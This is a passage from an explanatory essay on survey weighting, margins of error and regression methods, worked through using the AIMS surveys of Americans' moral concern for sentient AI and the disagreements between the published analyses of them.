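where n is the number of respondents. If everyone has the same weight, the result is 1. In the raking example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 116.2, so the design effect is 100 × 116.2 ÷ 100², or about 1.16. The variance of an estimate is therefore about 16 percent higher than it would be with equal weights.

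The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. Here it is 100 ÷ 1.16, or about 86, so the 100 weighted answers are about as precise as 86 answers from a simple random sample.

For the first AIMS wave, Pauketat and colleagues report 1,232 respondents and a design effect of 1.308, which gives an effective sample size of 942. For a share near 50 percent, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), a standard formula that ABC News publishes with its polling standards. The margin is 2.8 percentage points with n = 1,232 and 3.2 with the effective sample size. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a 31 percent increase in variance widens it by only about 14 percent.

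The later samples lost less. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes one of them, a one-off supplementary survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports another, the 2024 wave.

| AIMS sample | Respondents | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin, equal weights | Margin, actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
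| 2021 | 1,232 | 1.308 | 942 | ±2.8 | ±3.2 |
| 2023 | 1,169 | 1.05 | 1,109 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| 2023 supplement | 1,099 | 1.02 | 1,082 | ±3.0 | ±3.0 |
| 2024 (Ipsos) | 1,099 | 1.07 | 1,023 | ±3.0 | ±3.1 |

(The researchers rounded the later design effects, so the division does not come out exactly.)

The design effect for 2021 is unexpectedly high. The demographic table that Anthis and colleagues published shows the sample within about three points of the population on every trait, and gaps that small should give a design effect only a few hundredths above 1. The most likely explanation is that the table and the weights use different population figures. The table's benchmarks came from the sample providers, and they list 45 percent of adults as 55 or older in 2021 but only 39 percent in 2023, which can't be a real change. The researchers weighted the 2021 data to census estimates from 2017.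 If the quotas followed one set of figures and the weights another, the weighting had to reverse some of the quotas' effect on the sample.

The margins in the table are also calculated as if everyone answered the question, but often some people don't. AIMS agreement percentages leave out people who chose "no opinion", who in 2021 made up on average 17 percent of respondents on the questions about how to treat sentient AIs. With 17 percent fewer answers and the same design effect, the margin would be about 3.5 points, so a result such as 48 percent agreement could represent either a minority or a majority.

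Kish's formula is an approximation that assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers, as *balance* (2023) explains. If education strongly predicts an answer, weighting the sample to match the population's share of people with degrees also removes some of the random variation between samples, so the formula overstates the loss of precision. The design effect also measures only precision, so an unweighted sample has a design effect of 1 even if it represents the population poorly.

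### Why researchers trim weights

A few very large weights can make a survey's estimates much less reliable. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of the population but only 5 of a survey's 1,000 respondents. Each of the five gets a weight of 10, and the other 995 get about 0.95 each. The design effect is 1.41, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 711. If two of the five hold unusual views, the national result moves by about two percentage points.

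Trimming limits the size of the weights. With a maximum of 5 in this example, the design effect drops to 1.08 and the effective sample size rises back to 926. But the group now makes up only 2.5 percent of the weighted sample, half its true share. If its members think differently from everyone else, the result is biased.

Pew Research Center trims about the largest and smallest 1 percent of the weights in its annual reference survey. Ferreira describes a method that calculates the cutoff instead, picking the one with the smallest estimated sum of squared bias and variance.

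Having too many respondents from one group does much less harm than having too few. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) explains that reducing a large group's weight only wastes some data, while increasing a small group's weight magnifies the noise in a handful of answers. Kolenikov therefore recommends at least 50 respondents in every category used for weighting. Some AIMS categories are smaller, such as Native Americans, who made up about 1 percent of the 2021 sample, or roughly a dozen people. But trimming large weights would have done little for the later AIMS samples, which had design effects of 1.02 to 1.07.

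### What "nationally representative" means here

The AIMS researchers call their samples nationally representative, meaning they used quotas and weights to match the population on six traits. They did not select Americans at random.

*Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The researchers decide whom to invite, usually by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in it. Quotas don't change this, because the panel company can fill them only with people who have already volunteered.

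Ipsos offers both kinds. Besides iSay, it runs KnowledgePanel, which has about 60,000 members. *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel* (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this panel recruits by sampling addresses across the country. Pew also recruits its panel at random and gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who have none at home. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reports that 11,201 of the 12,932 members sampled for a survey on AI responded.

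A margin of error describes how much results would vary if researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the population. The AIMS survey used volunteers instead, so its margin of about 3 points holds only if the weighted sample behaves like a random one. The margin is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

Professional bodies are wary of such margins. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), allows researchers with a non-probability sample to report precision only if they explain in detail the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. An earlier AAPOR report, which Langer (2026) quotes, advises against claiming "representativeness" for volunteer panels at all. Ipsos (2022) warned in one of its own political polls that statistical "margins of error are not applicable to online polls".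 It instead reported a "credibility interval" of ±3.8 points for 1,003 respondents, compared with the ±3.1 that the standard formula would have given.

Randomly selected samples can also fail to match the population, because most people who receive an invitation ignore it. Bailey describes a Pew poll that contacted people at random, yet the share of young people among its respondents was 10 percentage points too low and the share of people with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high. Probability and nonprobability surveys therefore both need weights, and assumptions to justify those weights. Brick argues that the assumptions are easier to defend for probability samples, since researchers know something about the people who did not respond.

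Comparisons of survey estimates with known facts support Brick. Pew Research Center (2023) compared weighted estimates with 28 benchmarks, many from government statistics, and found an average error of 2.6 points for probability panels and 5.8 points for opt-in samples. These figures can't be applied directly to moral concern for AI, because no official statistic measures it, but they suggest that self-selection can matter more than sampling error.

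A bigger sample would not help much with bias from self-selection. Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that pollsters should report a total margin of error that covers both random variation and bias. If self-selection shifted a 2021 AIMS percentage by 5 points, the typical total error, including sampling error, would be about 5.3 points. Ten times as many respondents would reduce it only to about 5.0.

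### The assumption behind the weights

Weighting removes bias if, within each weighted group, the people who answered resemble the people who did not. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) gives two main formal conditions for volunteer samples. Among people with the same weighting traits, taking part must be unrelated to how they would answer, and everyone in the population must have some chance of taking part.

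The second part is false for any online panel. Brick cites a Pew estimate that 5 percent of American adults do not use the internet, and many more would never join a panel. Weighting can represent these people only indirectly, by giving more influence to respondents of the same age, education and so on, and it assumes that the two groups think alike.

The raking example shows what happens when the first part fails. In that sample, 60 percent of respondents with degrees supported legal rights for sentient AIs. The true figure among all people with degrees could be 50 percent if those who join online panels are unusually enthusiastic about technology. The weighted estimate of overall support would still be 47 percent, though the true figure would be 43.5 percent, because raking adjusts the share of people with degrees in the sample but not which of them joined the panel.

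This is a realistic worry for AI attitudes. In the 2022 survey, science fiction fans showed more moral concern for AI, and conservatives possibly showed less. AIMS does not weight on either trait, so its weighting would not correct a surplus of fans or liberals within the weighted groups. Pew Research Center cites two studies of opt-in samples in which weighting on demographics often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased it. In an earlier Pew comparison of nine opt-in samples, the one with the lowest average bias was also adjusted for traits such as internet use, party and ideology. The AIMS researchers have since tested the assumption by giving the same questionnaire to people from two sources.

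Weighting also relies on respondents telling the truth about themselves. Brick cites research on opt-in panels in which suspiciously many respondents claimed to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for more paid surveys. In a follow-up, more than 5 percent said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Raking can give people who lie about their demographics extra weight if the group they claim to belong to is underrepresented in the sample. AIMS removes people who fail an attention check, but attentive respondents can pass it and still lie about their age.

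These problems are worse for national percentages than for predictors. Bailey and Brick accept that volunteer samples can be a reasonable way to explore relationships between traits. If everyone on a panel is slightly fonder of technology than the public, average concern for AI may come out too high while the difference between young and old stays about right. But self-selection can differ between groups. According to Dutwin (2025), opt-in estimates often come close to national benchmarks but become less stable within demographic subgroups. If the only retirees who join online panels are those who like technology, while young people of all kinds join, the older respondents will be more like the younger ones than older people in general are, and age will appear to predict concern less strongly than it does.

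## How traits are tested in weighted data

After setting the weights, researchers turn each person's answers into scores and use the scores to build a table of which traits predict moral concern. Some of the choices they make in these steps change the results.

### From answers to scores

Pauketat and colleagues built twelve indices for the 2021 AIMS wave. AS Treatment (AS stands for artificial sentience) averages six agreement items, including the ones about torture and the moral circle. Pro-AS Activism averages nine, including support for legal rights and willingness to join a demonstration. AI Moral Concern averages the ratings of the eleven kinds of machine.

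How much steadier an average is than a single answer depends on the number of items and how closely they agree. If k items all correlate with one another at r, the reliability of their average, which Cronbach's alpha estimates, is

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025), which analyses the 2021 and 2023 waves together, reports an alpha of 0.75 for the two techno-animism items. This means the two items correlate at about 0.6, and four items that correlated equally well would have an alpha of 0.86. Noise in an index weakens its correlations with other variables. If the true correlation between techno-animism and some outcome were 0.50, an index with an alpha of 0.75 would show about 0.43. The four anthropomorphism items, with an alpha of 0.94, would show 0.48 for the same true correlation. Any comparison of the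 two traits therefore slightly understates techno-animism relative to anthropomorphism.

The same survey items can be an outcome in one analysis and a predictor in another. Three AIMS items ask about global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. The 2021 analysis averages them into a measure called AS Caution and treats it as one of the forms of moral consideration to predict, although it turned out to be uncorrelated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. A person might want to ban sentient AI to spare it suffering, or to protect people from it. *World-Making* averages the same three items into a predictor called policy attitudes. The two analyses also scale anthropomorphism differently. The 2021 analysis sums four answers and *World-Making* averages them, so the same relationship would have an unstandardised coefficient four times as large in *World-Making*.

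### What happens to "No opinion"

AIMS respondents choose one of six levels of agreement or "No opinion". To build the indices, the researchers code the six levels as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and "No opinion" as 4. In 2021, an average of 17 percent of respondents chose "No opinion" on the items about treating sentient AIs, 18 percent on the items about activism, 11 percent on those about threat and 4 percent on those about animals.

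Recoding people without an opinion to the midpoint pulls averages towards 4. If people with an opinion average 5.5 on an item and the other 17 percent of the sample are recoded to 4, the average falls to 5.2. The recoding can strengthen or weaken correlations. Suppose an item averages 4 and correlates at 0.50 with a trait that everyone rated on a slider. If the 17 percent without an opinion are otherwise typical, the recoding lowers the correlation to about 0.46, because these people now have the same item score whatever their level of the trait.

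Recoding "No opinion" as 4 can instead raise the correlation between two agreement items. Suppose two unrelated items each have an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 among people with an opinion. If the same 17 percent choose "No opinion" on both, their recoded answers fall below the average on both, which creates a correlation of about 0.15. If one average were 5.5 and the other 2.5, the correlation would be about −0.15. The effect is small when the averages are close to 4. Perceived threat and support for the bans average 4.5 and 4.6 across the two waves, so the recoding contributes almost nothing to their correlation of 0.47.

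The researchers considered excluding people who chose "No opinion" but kept them because excluding them would have reduced statistical power, and because people without an opinion may differ systematically from everyone else. An analysis of the nine activism items that kept only people with an opinion on all nine would lose at least 18 percent of the sample. If people chose "No opinion" on each item independently, it would lose 84 percent. The remaining people would also no longer match the census, because the researchers calculated the weights for the full sample. A compromise would be to average the items on which each person gave an opinion.

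Keeping everyone also has a drawback, because "No opinion" does not always mean neutral. Pauketat and colleagues offered the option partly for people who don't believe AI can be sentient. A firm sceptic who picks it is scored 4, the same as someone who is undecided.

The published percentages leave out respondents who had no opinion, while the index built from the same items scores them as 4. In 2021, 48.25 percent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle. If 17 percent of respondents had no opinion, about 40 percent of all respondents agreed and 43 percent disagreed. (The 17 percent is an average over six items, so the split for this one is approximate.) By the same arithmetic, the 75 percent who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect were about 62 percent of all respondents. Either denominator is valid, but the same answers about the moral circle could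 be reported as "nearly half of Americans" or "two in five Americans" agreeing.

### Weighted least squares

An ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors. Weighted least squares multiplies each person's squared error by their survey weight before adding them up. With one predictor, the slope is

slope = Σ w(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ w(x − x̄)²

where w is a person's weight, x their trait, y their moral concern, and x̄ and ȳ the weighted averages. With several predictors, the coefficients are

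b = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWy

Here X is a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each predictor, plus a column of ones for the intercept. W is a table with the weights on its diagonal, and y is the column of outcomes.

The five invented respondents from the first section had an unweighted slope of 0.04. If A has a weight of 2, B and C have 0.5 each, and D and E have 1 each, the weighted averages are 34 for feelings and 2.9 for concern. The top of the fraction is then 177 and the bottom is 5,220, so the slope falls to 0.034. It falls because A, who attributes no feelings to AI, has more concern than the original line predicts and now counts twice.

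The researchers turn each demographic category into a column of zeros and ones, leaving out the largest group as the comparison. The coefficient for vegans is therefore the estimated difference in the outcome between vegans and meat-eaters, with the other predictors held fixed. In AIMS, they enter demographics into the regression first and psychological traits second.

### Why the standard errors need adjusting

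A standard error measures how much a coefficient would typically vary from sample to sample, and dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives the t-statistic used to calculate its p-value. Basic regression software can produce the right weighted coefficient but the wrong standard error, because it may treat survey weights as another kind of weight. In some laboratory work, a weight of 2 means that a measurement is twice as precise, and in a compressed dataset it means that two people gave identical answers. In a survey, it means that one person's answers stand in for those of two people.

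The usual correction estimates the variance of the coefficients as

(XᵀWX)⁻¹ (Σ w²e² xxᵀ) (XᵀWX)⁻¹

where e is a respondent's error, the gap between the actual and predicted outcome, and x is that respondent's row of predictors written as a column. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator because the same term stands on both sides. The squared weights in the middle make the difference. A person with a weight of 2 adds four times as much to the uncertainty as a person with a weight of 1 and the same error.

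For a simple average, the uncorrected standard error leaves out the design effect, so the correct standard error for 2021 is about 14 percent larger. A t-statistic of 2.1 would drop to 1.84, and its p-value would rise from 0.036 to 0.066, so the result would no longer be significant. For a regression slope, the correction can be larger or smaller, depending on how the weights relate to the traits. The 2023 wave would usually need only a slight correction because its design effect is much smaller.

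A larger error can occur when the weights sum to the population size instead of the sample size. If software treats these weights as counts of respondents, it will calculate standard errors as if the survey had more than 200 million respondents instead of 1,200, and almost every trait will appear to be a significant predictor.

### Weights or controls

The AIMS regressions control for the same six demographic traits that determine the weights. Statisticians disagree about whether a regression like this needs weights as well.

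Those who would leave out the weights point out that the relationship a regression describes can be the same in an unbalanced sample. If each extra point of techno-animism goes with 0.3 points more concern at every age, then a sample of students and a sample of pensioners will both show 0.3, apart from sampling error. The controls already account for differences in average concern between the groups. Weighting would then widen the standard errors without correcting anything.

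The trouble is that slopes may differ between groups. Suppose a trait's slope is 0.5 among the young and 0.1 among the old, and the trait has the same average and spread in both. In a sample that is 70 percent young, an unweighted regression gives

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

If only 40 percent of the population is young, the average slope in the population is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

Controlling for age does not close this gap, because an ordinary control lets the young and the old differ in their average concern but forces them to share one slope. Weighting closes it. Each young respondent gets a weight of 40/70, or 0.57, each old one gets 60/30, or 2, and the regression returns 0.26. (The equal spread matters because groups in which a trait varies more have more influence on the slope. If the young were twice as spread out, the unweighted slope would be 0.46.)

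Opponents of weighting reasonably object that neither age group has a slope of 0.26. They would instead add an interaction, a term that lets the slope differ by age, and report 0.5 and 0.1. Anyone who wants the national average can then calculate it from the population shares. But this works only for differences that the researcher thought to include. With six weighting traits and a dozen predictors, there are too many possible interactions to test with 1,200 people, and weighting gives the population average for all of them without anyone having to specify which groups differ. Weighting also offers some protection when the regression fits the wrong shape to a control, for instance a straight line when concern rises and then falls with age.

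Weighting seems the better default for a claim about Americans in general, with the unweighted regression as a check. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain, the researchers have probably missed an interaction or a curved relationship and should look for it. Neither method helps if the relationship between a trait and moral concern is different for young people who join survey panels than for those who don't.

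Weighting the regressions probably matters little in AIMS. People aged 18 to 34 made up 22 percent of the 2021 sample, against a benchmark of 24 percent. Even if the slopes for this group and for older respondents were as different as 0.5 and 0.1, that two-point gap would move the overall slope by only 0.008, and a six-point gap would move it by 0.024. The researchers have done it both ways. Their 2021 analysis uses weighted regressions, while Pauketat and colleagues describe the regressions in *World-Making* as ordinary least squares, mention no weights, and include all six weighting traits among the controls.

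### Analyses of variance

The researchers also leave the weights out of their analyses of variance, which test whether several averages differ by more than chance. They explain that such analyses are typically unweighted. The AIMS reports therefore show charts of weighted averages next to tests of unweighted ones.

In one of these tests, the researchers compared moral concern for the eleven kinds of machine in 2021. The F statistic was 161, meaning the averages varied about 161 times as much as expected from noise alone. The effect size was more modest, with the kind of machine accounting for about 5 percent of the variance in the ratings. Because every respondent rated all eleven, an unbalanced sample affects the comparison only if different groups, such as older and younger people, rank the machines differently.

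Weighting made almost no difference to comparisons between machines in the 2023 data, where the researchers tested all 55 pairs with and without weights. In the unweighted tests by Pauketat and colleagues, five pairs did not differ significantly, one of them being cleaning robots and virtual avatars. The same five did not differ significantly in the weighted tests in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of their 2025 paper. For ratings of how connected each machine is to humans, twenty pairs did not differ significantly in the unweighted tests, and eighteen of those twenty did not in the weighted tests. The other two barely reached significance when weighted, with uncorrected p-values of 0.047 and 0.0499.

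### When two traits overlap

A bigger problem for the table of predictors is that some of the traits are hard to tell apart. In *World-Making*, techno-animism and anthropomorphism correlate at 0.75. When a regression has two predictors with a correlation of r, the variance of each coefficient increases by the factor

1 ÷ (1 − r²) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5625) = 2.29

Because the traits are correlated, the standard error is 1.51 times what it would be if they were unrelated. To get the precision back, the researchers would need 2.29 times as many respondents (the square of 1.51). Adding mind perception as a third trait raises the standard error for anthropomorphism to about 1.7 times what it would be with unrelated traits, because mind perception and anthropomorphism correlate at 0.68.

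The intuition is that a regression can separate two traits only by comparing people who are high on one and low on the other, and there are few such people here. There may be even fewer than the 0.75 suggests, because noise in the two indices hides some of the overlap. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, a standard correction, gives

0.75 ÷ √(0.75 × 0.94) = 0.89

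As AIMS measures them, the belief that machines have spirits and the belief that they have minds are nearly the same trait. This makes sense, since someone who thinks artificial beings contain a spirit is unlikely to rate the average robot's consciousness at zero.

Overlap also magnifies small differences. One *World-Making* outcome is how far people expect future sentient AIs to serve as subjects in scientific and medical research. It correlates at 0.27 with techno-animism and 0.31 with anthropomorphism, which is nearly the same. In a regression with only these two predictors, the standardised coefficients would be

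techno-animism: (0.27 − 0.75 × 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.75²) = 0.09

anthropomorphism: (0.31 − 0.75 × 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.75²) = 0.25

The correlations differ by only 0.04, but the coefficients differ by 0.16. In the published regression, which has many more predictors, the coefficients are 0.03 and 0.12, and only the second is significant. As with feelings in the invented data, the small coefficient does not mean that techno-animism is unrelated to the expectation.

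For the same reason, the researchers' finding from the 2021 wave that anthropomorphism was a weaker and less consistent predictor of moral consideration than techno-animism calls for some caution, although they had found the same in their 2022 survey. *World-Making* reports coefficients of 0.20 for techno-animism and 0.21 for anthropomorphism in predicting the expectation that AI welfare will be an important social issue. For the importance of reducing unhappiness among sentient AIs, the coefficients are 0.15 and 0.21. Both outcomes are forecasts about an imagined future rather than measures of moral concern, so these results do not refute the earlier finding, but they do suggest that which of these two similar traits is the stronger predictor depends on the question. The evidence for their combined contribution is much stronger than the evidence for how much each contributes separately.

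Dropping one of the two traits would shrink the standard error of the other, but it would also attribute most of their shared variance to the remaining trait, making it look stronger than it is. Testing the two together, or writing survey items that separate them, would be more useful.

### Two lists of what changed from 2021 to 2023

The AIMS researchers asked the same questions in late 2021 and in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They published two analyses of what had changed, and the lists of changes in the two analyses differ considerably.

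In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices and found nine significant changes after correcting for multiple tests. People felt more threatened by AI, perceived more mind in it (particularly the ability to think analytically), reported more exposure to stories and information about it, and considered sentient AI within a century more likely. Of the eleven kinds of machine, they name only animal-like companion robots as receiving significantly more moral concern. Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, found that moral concern rose significantly for ten of the eleven kinds, all except video game characters, as did scores on all four mind perception items. They also found that agreement that humans may use artificial beings however they want rose from 48.5 to 54.2 percent.

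The most obvious possible explanation is the false discovery rate. Anthis and colleagues called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.05, then checked whether it remained significant after correction at a rate of 10 percent, which is lenient. The 2023 report does not state its rate, but 5 percent is common. The rate matters for borderline results. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 57.7 to 61.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.046 before correction and 0.1005 after, so it narrowly missed even the 10 percent cutoff.

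But a stricter rate cannot explain the whole difference. If nine of 93 tests pass at a rate of 5 percent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure passes every result with a p-value up to at least 0.0048 (0.05 × 9 ÷ 93). Excluding questions about when sentient AI will arrive, Anthis and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for eight changes, so all eight should be among the nine in the 2023 report. But that report also counts the changes for companion robots and for exposure to AI narratives, which are not among the eight, so the total should be at least ten.

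The two analyses must therefore differ in how they calculated the p-values. Anthis and colleagues give an average and a standard error for each year for the four mind perception items, so these items can be used to locate the discrepancy. A simple test divides the change in an item's average by the standard error of that change, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

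| Capacity attributed to current AIs | 2021 | 2023 | Change ÷ standard error | p, simple test | p, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 4.0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 2.2 | 0.027 | below 0.001 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 2.0 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 2.0 | 0.048 | below 0.001 |

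With the simple test, only the change for analytical thinking would remain significant after a correction for 93 comparisons, which fits the emphasis in the 2023 report. For the item on emotions to reach a p-value below 0.001, the standard error of the change would have to be about 0.76 instead of 1.26, as if each wave had nearly three times as many respondents. The paper describes the test as a generalised linear regression of the answers on time, but this alone would not produce such a small standard error. The weights would not either, because their design effects are far too low. The reason might be an extra control or a different standard error formula, but the published descriptions do not establish it. Pauketat and colleagues have made the data from both waves public, so another researcher could investigate the difference.

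The reason for the difference is clearer for the timing of sentient AI. People typed in the number of years until they expected it. The median fell from ten years to five, which the 2023 report calls a non-significant change. Anthis and colleagues instead split the answers into the share who said "already", the share who said "never" and the median among everyone else, and found that all three changed significantly. Splitting them is sensible, since a few answers in the thousands of years can distort an average.

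This was also the only question whose instructions changed. In 2021 people entered 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and in 2023 the codes were swapped. Someone who typed 0 without reading carefully would have counted as "never" in the first wave and "already" in the second. Answers to a separate question, which asked whether any existing AI is sentient ("yes", "no" or "not sure"), did not change significantly. Some of the apparent increase in the belief that sentient AI already exists may therefore come from the change in codes, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution.

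The changes in perceived threat, analytical ability and the likelihood of sentient AI within a century are the most reliable because they appear in both analyses. The rise in concern for nearly every kind of machine is less certain. Neither analysis showed a significant change on the general items, such as whether sentient AIs belong in the moral circle.

In both comparisons, the researchers weighted the 2021 wave to census estimates for 2017 and the 2023 wave to estimates for 2021, so a small part of any change could reflect a different mix of people in the target population. *World-Making* avoids this by including both year and demographics as predictors. After correction, it finds no change in any of its six forecasts about a future with sentient AI. However, its regressions also hold mind perception fixed. If ChatGPT led people to see more mind in AI, and that changed what they expect,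 the change would appear mostly as an effect of mind perception rather than of the year.

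## What national surveys in the United States find

In the 2021 AIMS wave, a vegan diet and frequent exposure to AI through stories, news and devices stood out as predictors of moral concern for AI. Pauketat and colleagues also found consistent differences by age and gender. Region, race or ethnicity, religiosity, education, income and politics each predicted only some outcomes. People showed more concern if they held techno-animist beliefs, tended to anthropomorphise technology or scored low on substratism.

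The researchers ran these regressions on six indices: AS Treatment, Pro-AS Activism, AI Moral Concern, Mind Perception, AS Caution and Malevolence Protection. The last averages three items, including whether sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain. Pauketat and colleagues report that exposure predicted five of the six indices, while owning a robotic or AI device predicted none. Since AS Caution is unrelated to the others, exposure must have predicted at least four of the five indices that measure moral consideration in the ordinary sense.

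### A few dozen vegans

The result for vegans fits the theory that some people care about more things than others do. It also avoids the problem of repeated wording, because the predictor is diet rather than another opinion about machines.

Very few Americans are vegan. In their 2024 national sample, Pauketat and colleagues found that 0.5 percent were, which is five or six people. The number in 2021 can be estimated from *World-Making*, which pools the 2021 and 2023 waves. The standard error of a group's coefficient is roughly the standard deviation of the regression's errors divided by the square root of the group's size. In one of its regressions, that standard deviation is about 1.03 and the vegan coefficient's standard error is 0.18. This implies about (1.03 ÷ 0.18)² = 33 vegans among the 2,401 respondents, and perhaps half of those vegans took part in 2021.

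On a seven-point index with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average for 17 people has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points. A true difference smaller than that would usually reach significance only if chance exaggerated it, so a significant coefficient for such a small group will nearly always look large.

In the *World-Making* regression that predicts how cruelly people expect future AIs to be treated, mind perception has a larger standardised coefficient (0.14) than being vegan (−0.06). The unstandardised coefficients reverse this order. The vegan coefficient is −0.62, the largest in size of any predictor, and the mind perception coefficient is only 0.01. This is because the vegan coefficient measures the difference between two groups, while the mind perception coefficient measures the effect of a single point on a 100-point scale.

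Vegans expected less cruelty than meat-eaters did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other five forecasts. Vegetarians, who numbered about 85 by the same calculation, did not differ significantly from meat-eaters on any of the six. These forecasts do not measure moral concern, so they neither contradict nor support the 2021 result.

The other evidence for a general breadth of concern is that people who showed more consideration for animals and the environment in 2021 also tended to show more for sentient AIs. But these questions repeated the same wording. After rating the statement about AIs, respondents rated "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and the same sentence about the environment. Someone who likes the phrase "moral circle", or doesn't understand it, will probably respond to all three similarly. In the 2022 survey, where the measures were less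 alike, they shared only about 7 percent of their variance.

### A result that looks backwards

One AIMS item measures perceived social norms: "Most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings." In 2021, respondents who agreed with this statement showed more moral concern for AI and more caution about developing it, although one would expect people surrounded by sceptics to care less. Pauketat and colleagues found this result ambiguous and declined to interpret it, noting that a single question is an unreliable measure.

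A likely contributor is the way the regression was built. The AIMS researchers entered all the psychological traits together, so the coefficient for norms compares people with the same substratism score. Suppose, with invented figures, that sceptical norms correlate at −0.10 with concern, substratism correlates at −0.40 with concern, and the two predictors correlate at 0.40 with each other. The standardised coefficient for norms is then

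(−0.10 − 0.40 × −0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40²) = 0.07

The correlation is negative, but the coefficient is positive. In a sample the size of AIMS, a value of 0.07 would be just about significant. In the 2022 survey, human-centric norms entered the regression one step before substratism and predicted more moral exclusion, consistent with the theory. That measure also covered more than beliefs about robot feelings, so the order of entry may be only part of the explanation.

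Another possible explanation is that people who care about AI are more aware of disagreeing with their friends. A third is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Yes-saying would link the norms item to the three bans that make up AS Caution, since respondents express both by agreeing.

A tendency to agree with whatever a statement says could have affected many of the survey's results. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 77 results, 18 were above the range the researchers had predicted before the survey and only 6 were below it. The researchers considered whether respondents were just being agreeable, but took some reassurance from the answers to less flattering statements. For instance, 80 percent agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, and 64 percent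 agreed that AIs may be harmful to people in the United States.

Those answers are evidence against the idea that people were trying to look kind, but they could still reflect yes-saying, the tendency to agree with kind and unkind statements alike. Yes-saying would inflate the association between techno-animism and AS Treatment, because respondents express both by agreeing with statements. It would also make the negative association between substratism and AS Treatment look weaker. Exposure and diet are less affected by this bias, since neither is measured by agreement with a statement.

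### Spirits and minds

In 2021, techno-animism predicted moral concern better than anthropomorphism did. The researchers then asked whether people respond to qualities that machines could share with any living thing, such as a survival instinct, and not only to specifically human ones.

The difference in strength depends partly on units, though. In the 2021 analysis, scores run from 0 to 40 for anthropomorphism and from 1 to 7 for techno-animism. Based on the spread of scores in *World-Making*, one standard deviation is about 11 points for anthropomorphism and 1.6 for techno-animism. Even if the two traits predicted an outcome equally well, the unstandardised coefficient for techno-animism would be nearly seven times as large. Techno-animism's greater consistency does not depend on units, but it is a weak basis for a theory about which qualities matter because the two traits overlap.

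### Age, politics and religion

The 2023 supplement shows demographic differences better, because Pauketat and colleagues left psychological traits out of its regressions. For example, if conservatives care less about AI because they are more substratist, the coefficient for politics will include that effect. Age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI each predicted at least five of eight indices. The researchers did not preregister these analyses.

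Only two of the eight indices are about how people should treat AI. One, AI Treatment, repeats the AS Treatment items without the word "sentient". The other covers views on what people would owe a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) if it became able to suffer. The remaining six cover caution, existential risk, threat, trust, positive emotions and mind perception. A trait could predict five of those six without predicting either treatment index.

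Even the mind perception index measures something quite different from moral concern. Only two of the fourteen capacities it averages, having feelings and experiencing emotions, are about experience. A factor analysis grouped those two separately. It placed "being friendly with humans" in a larger group with being rational and thinking analytically, so respondents apparently regarded a chatbot's friendliness as another skill.

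The 2024 wave shows the direction and size of some of these differences more clearly. The researchers gave the AIMS questionnaire to a national sample and a Prolific sample, then calculated how much of the gap between the two averages each trait could account for. The underlying coefficients can be calculated from their figures.

For example, the national sample scored 0.19 points higher on AS Treatment, and politics accounted for −26.8 percent of that gap, or −0.051 points. The national sample was 0.31 points more conservative on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). Each point towards the conservative end is therefore associated with a decrease of about 0.16 points in AS Treatment (−0.051 ÷ 0.31 ≈ −0.16). The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

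| Outcome | One point more conservative (1 to 5) | One point more exposure to AI (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AS Treatment (1 to 7) | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| Pro-AS Activism (1 to 7) | −0.15 | +0.22 |
| AI Moral Concern | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Mind Perception (0 to 100) | +0.8 | +3.3 |

These estimates are rough because they come from rounded figures and average the two samples without weights. The right-hand column also depends on the assumption that exposure is the average of the same two questions as in earlier waves.

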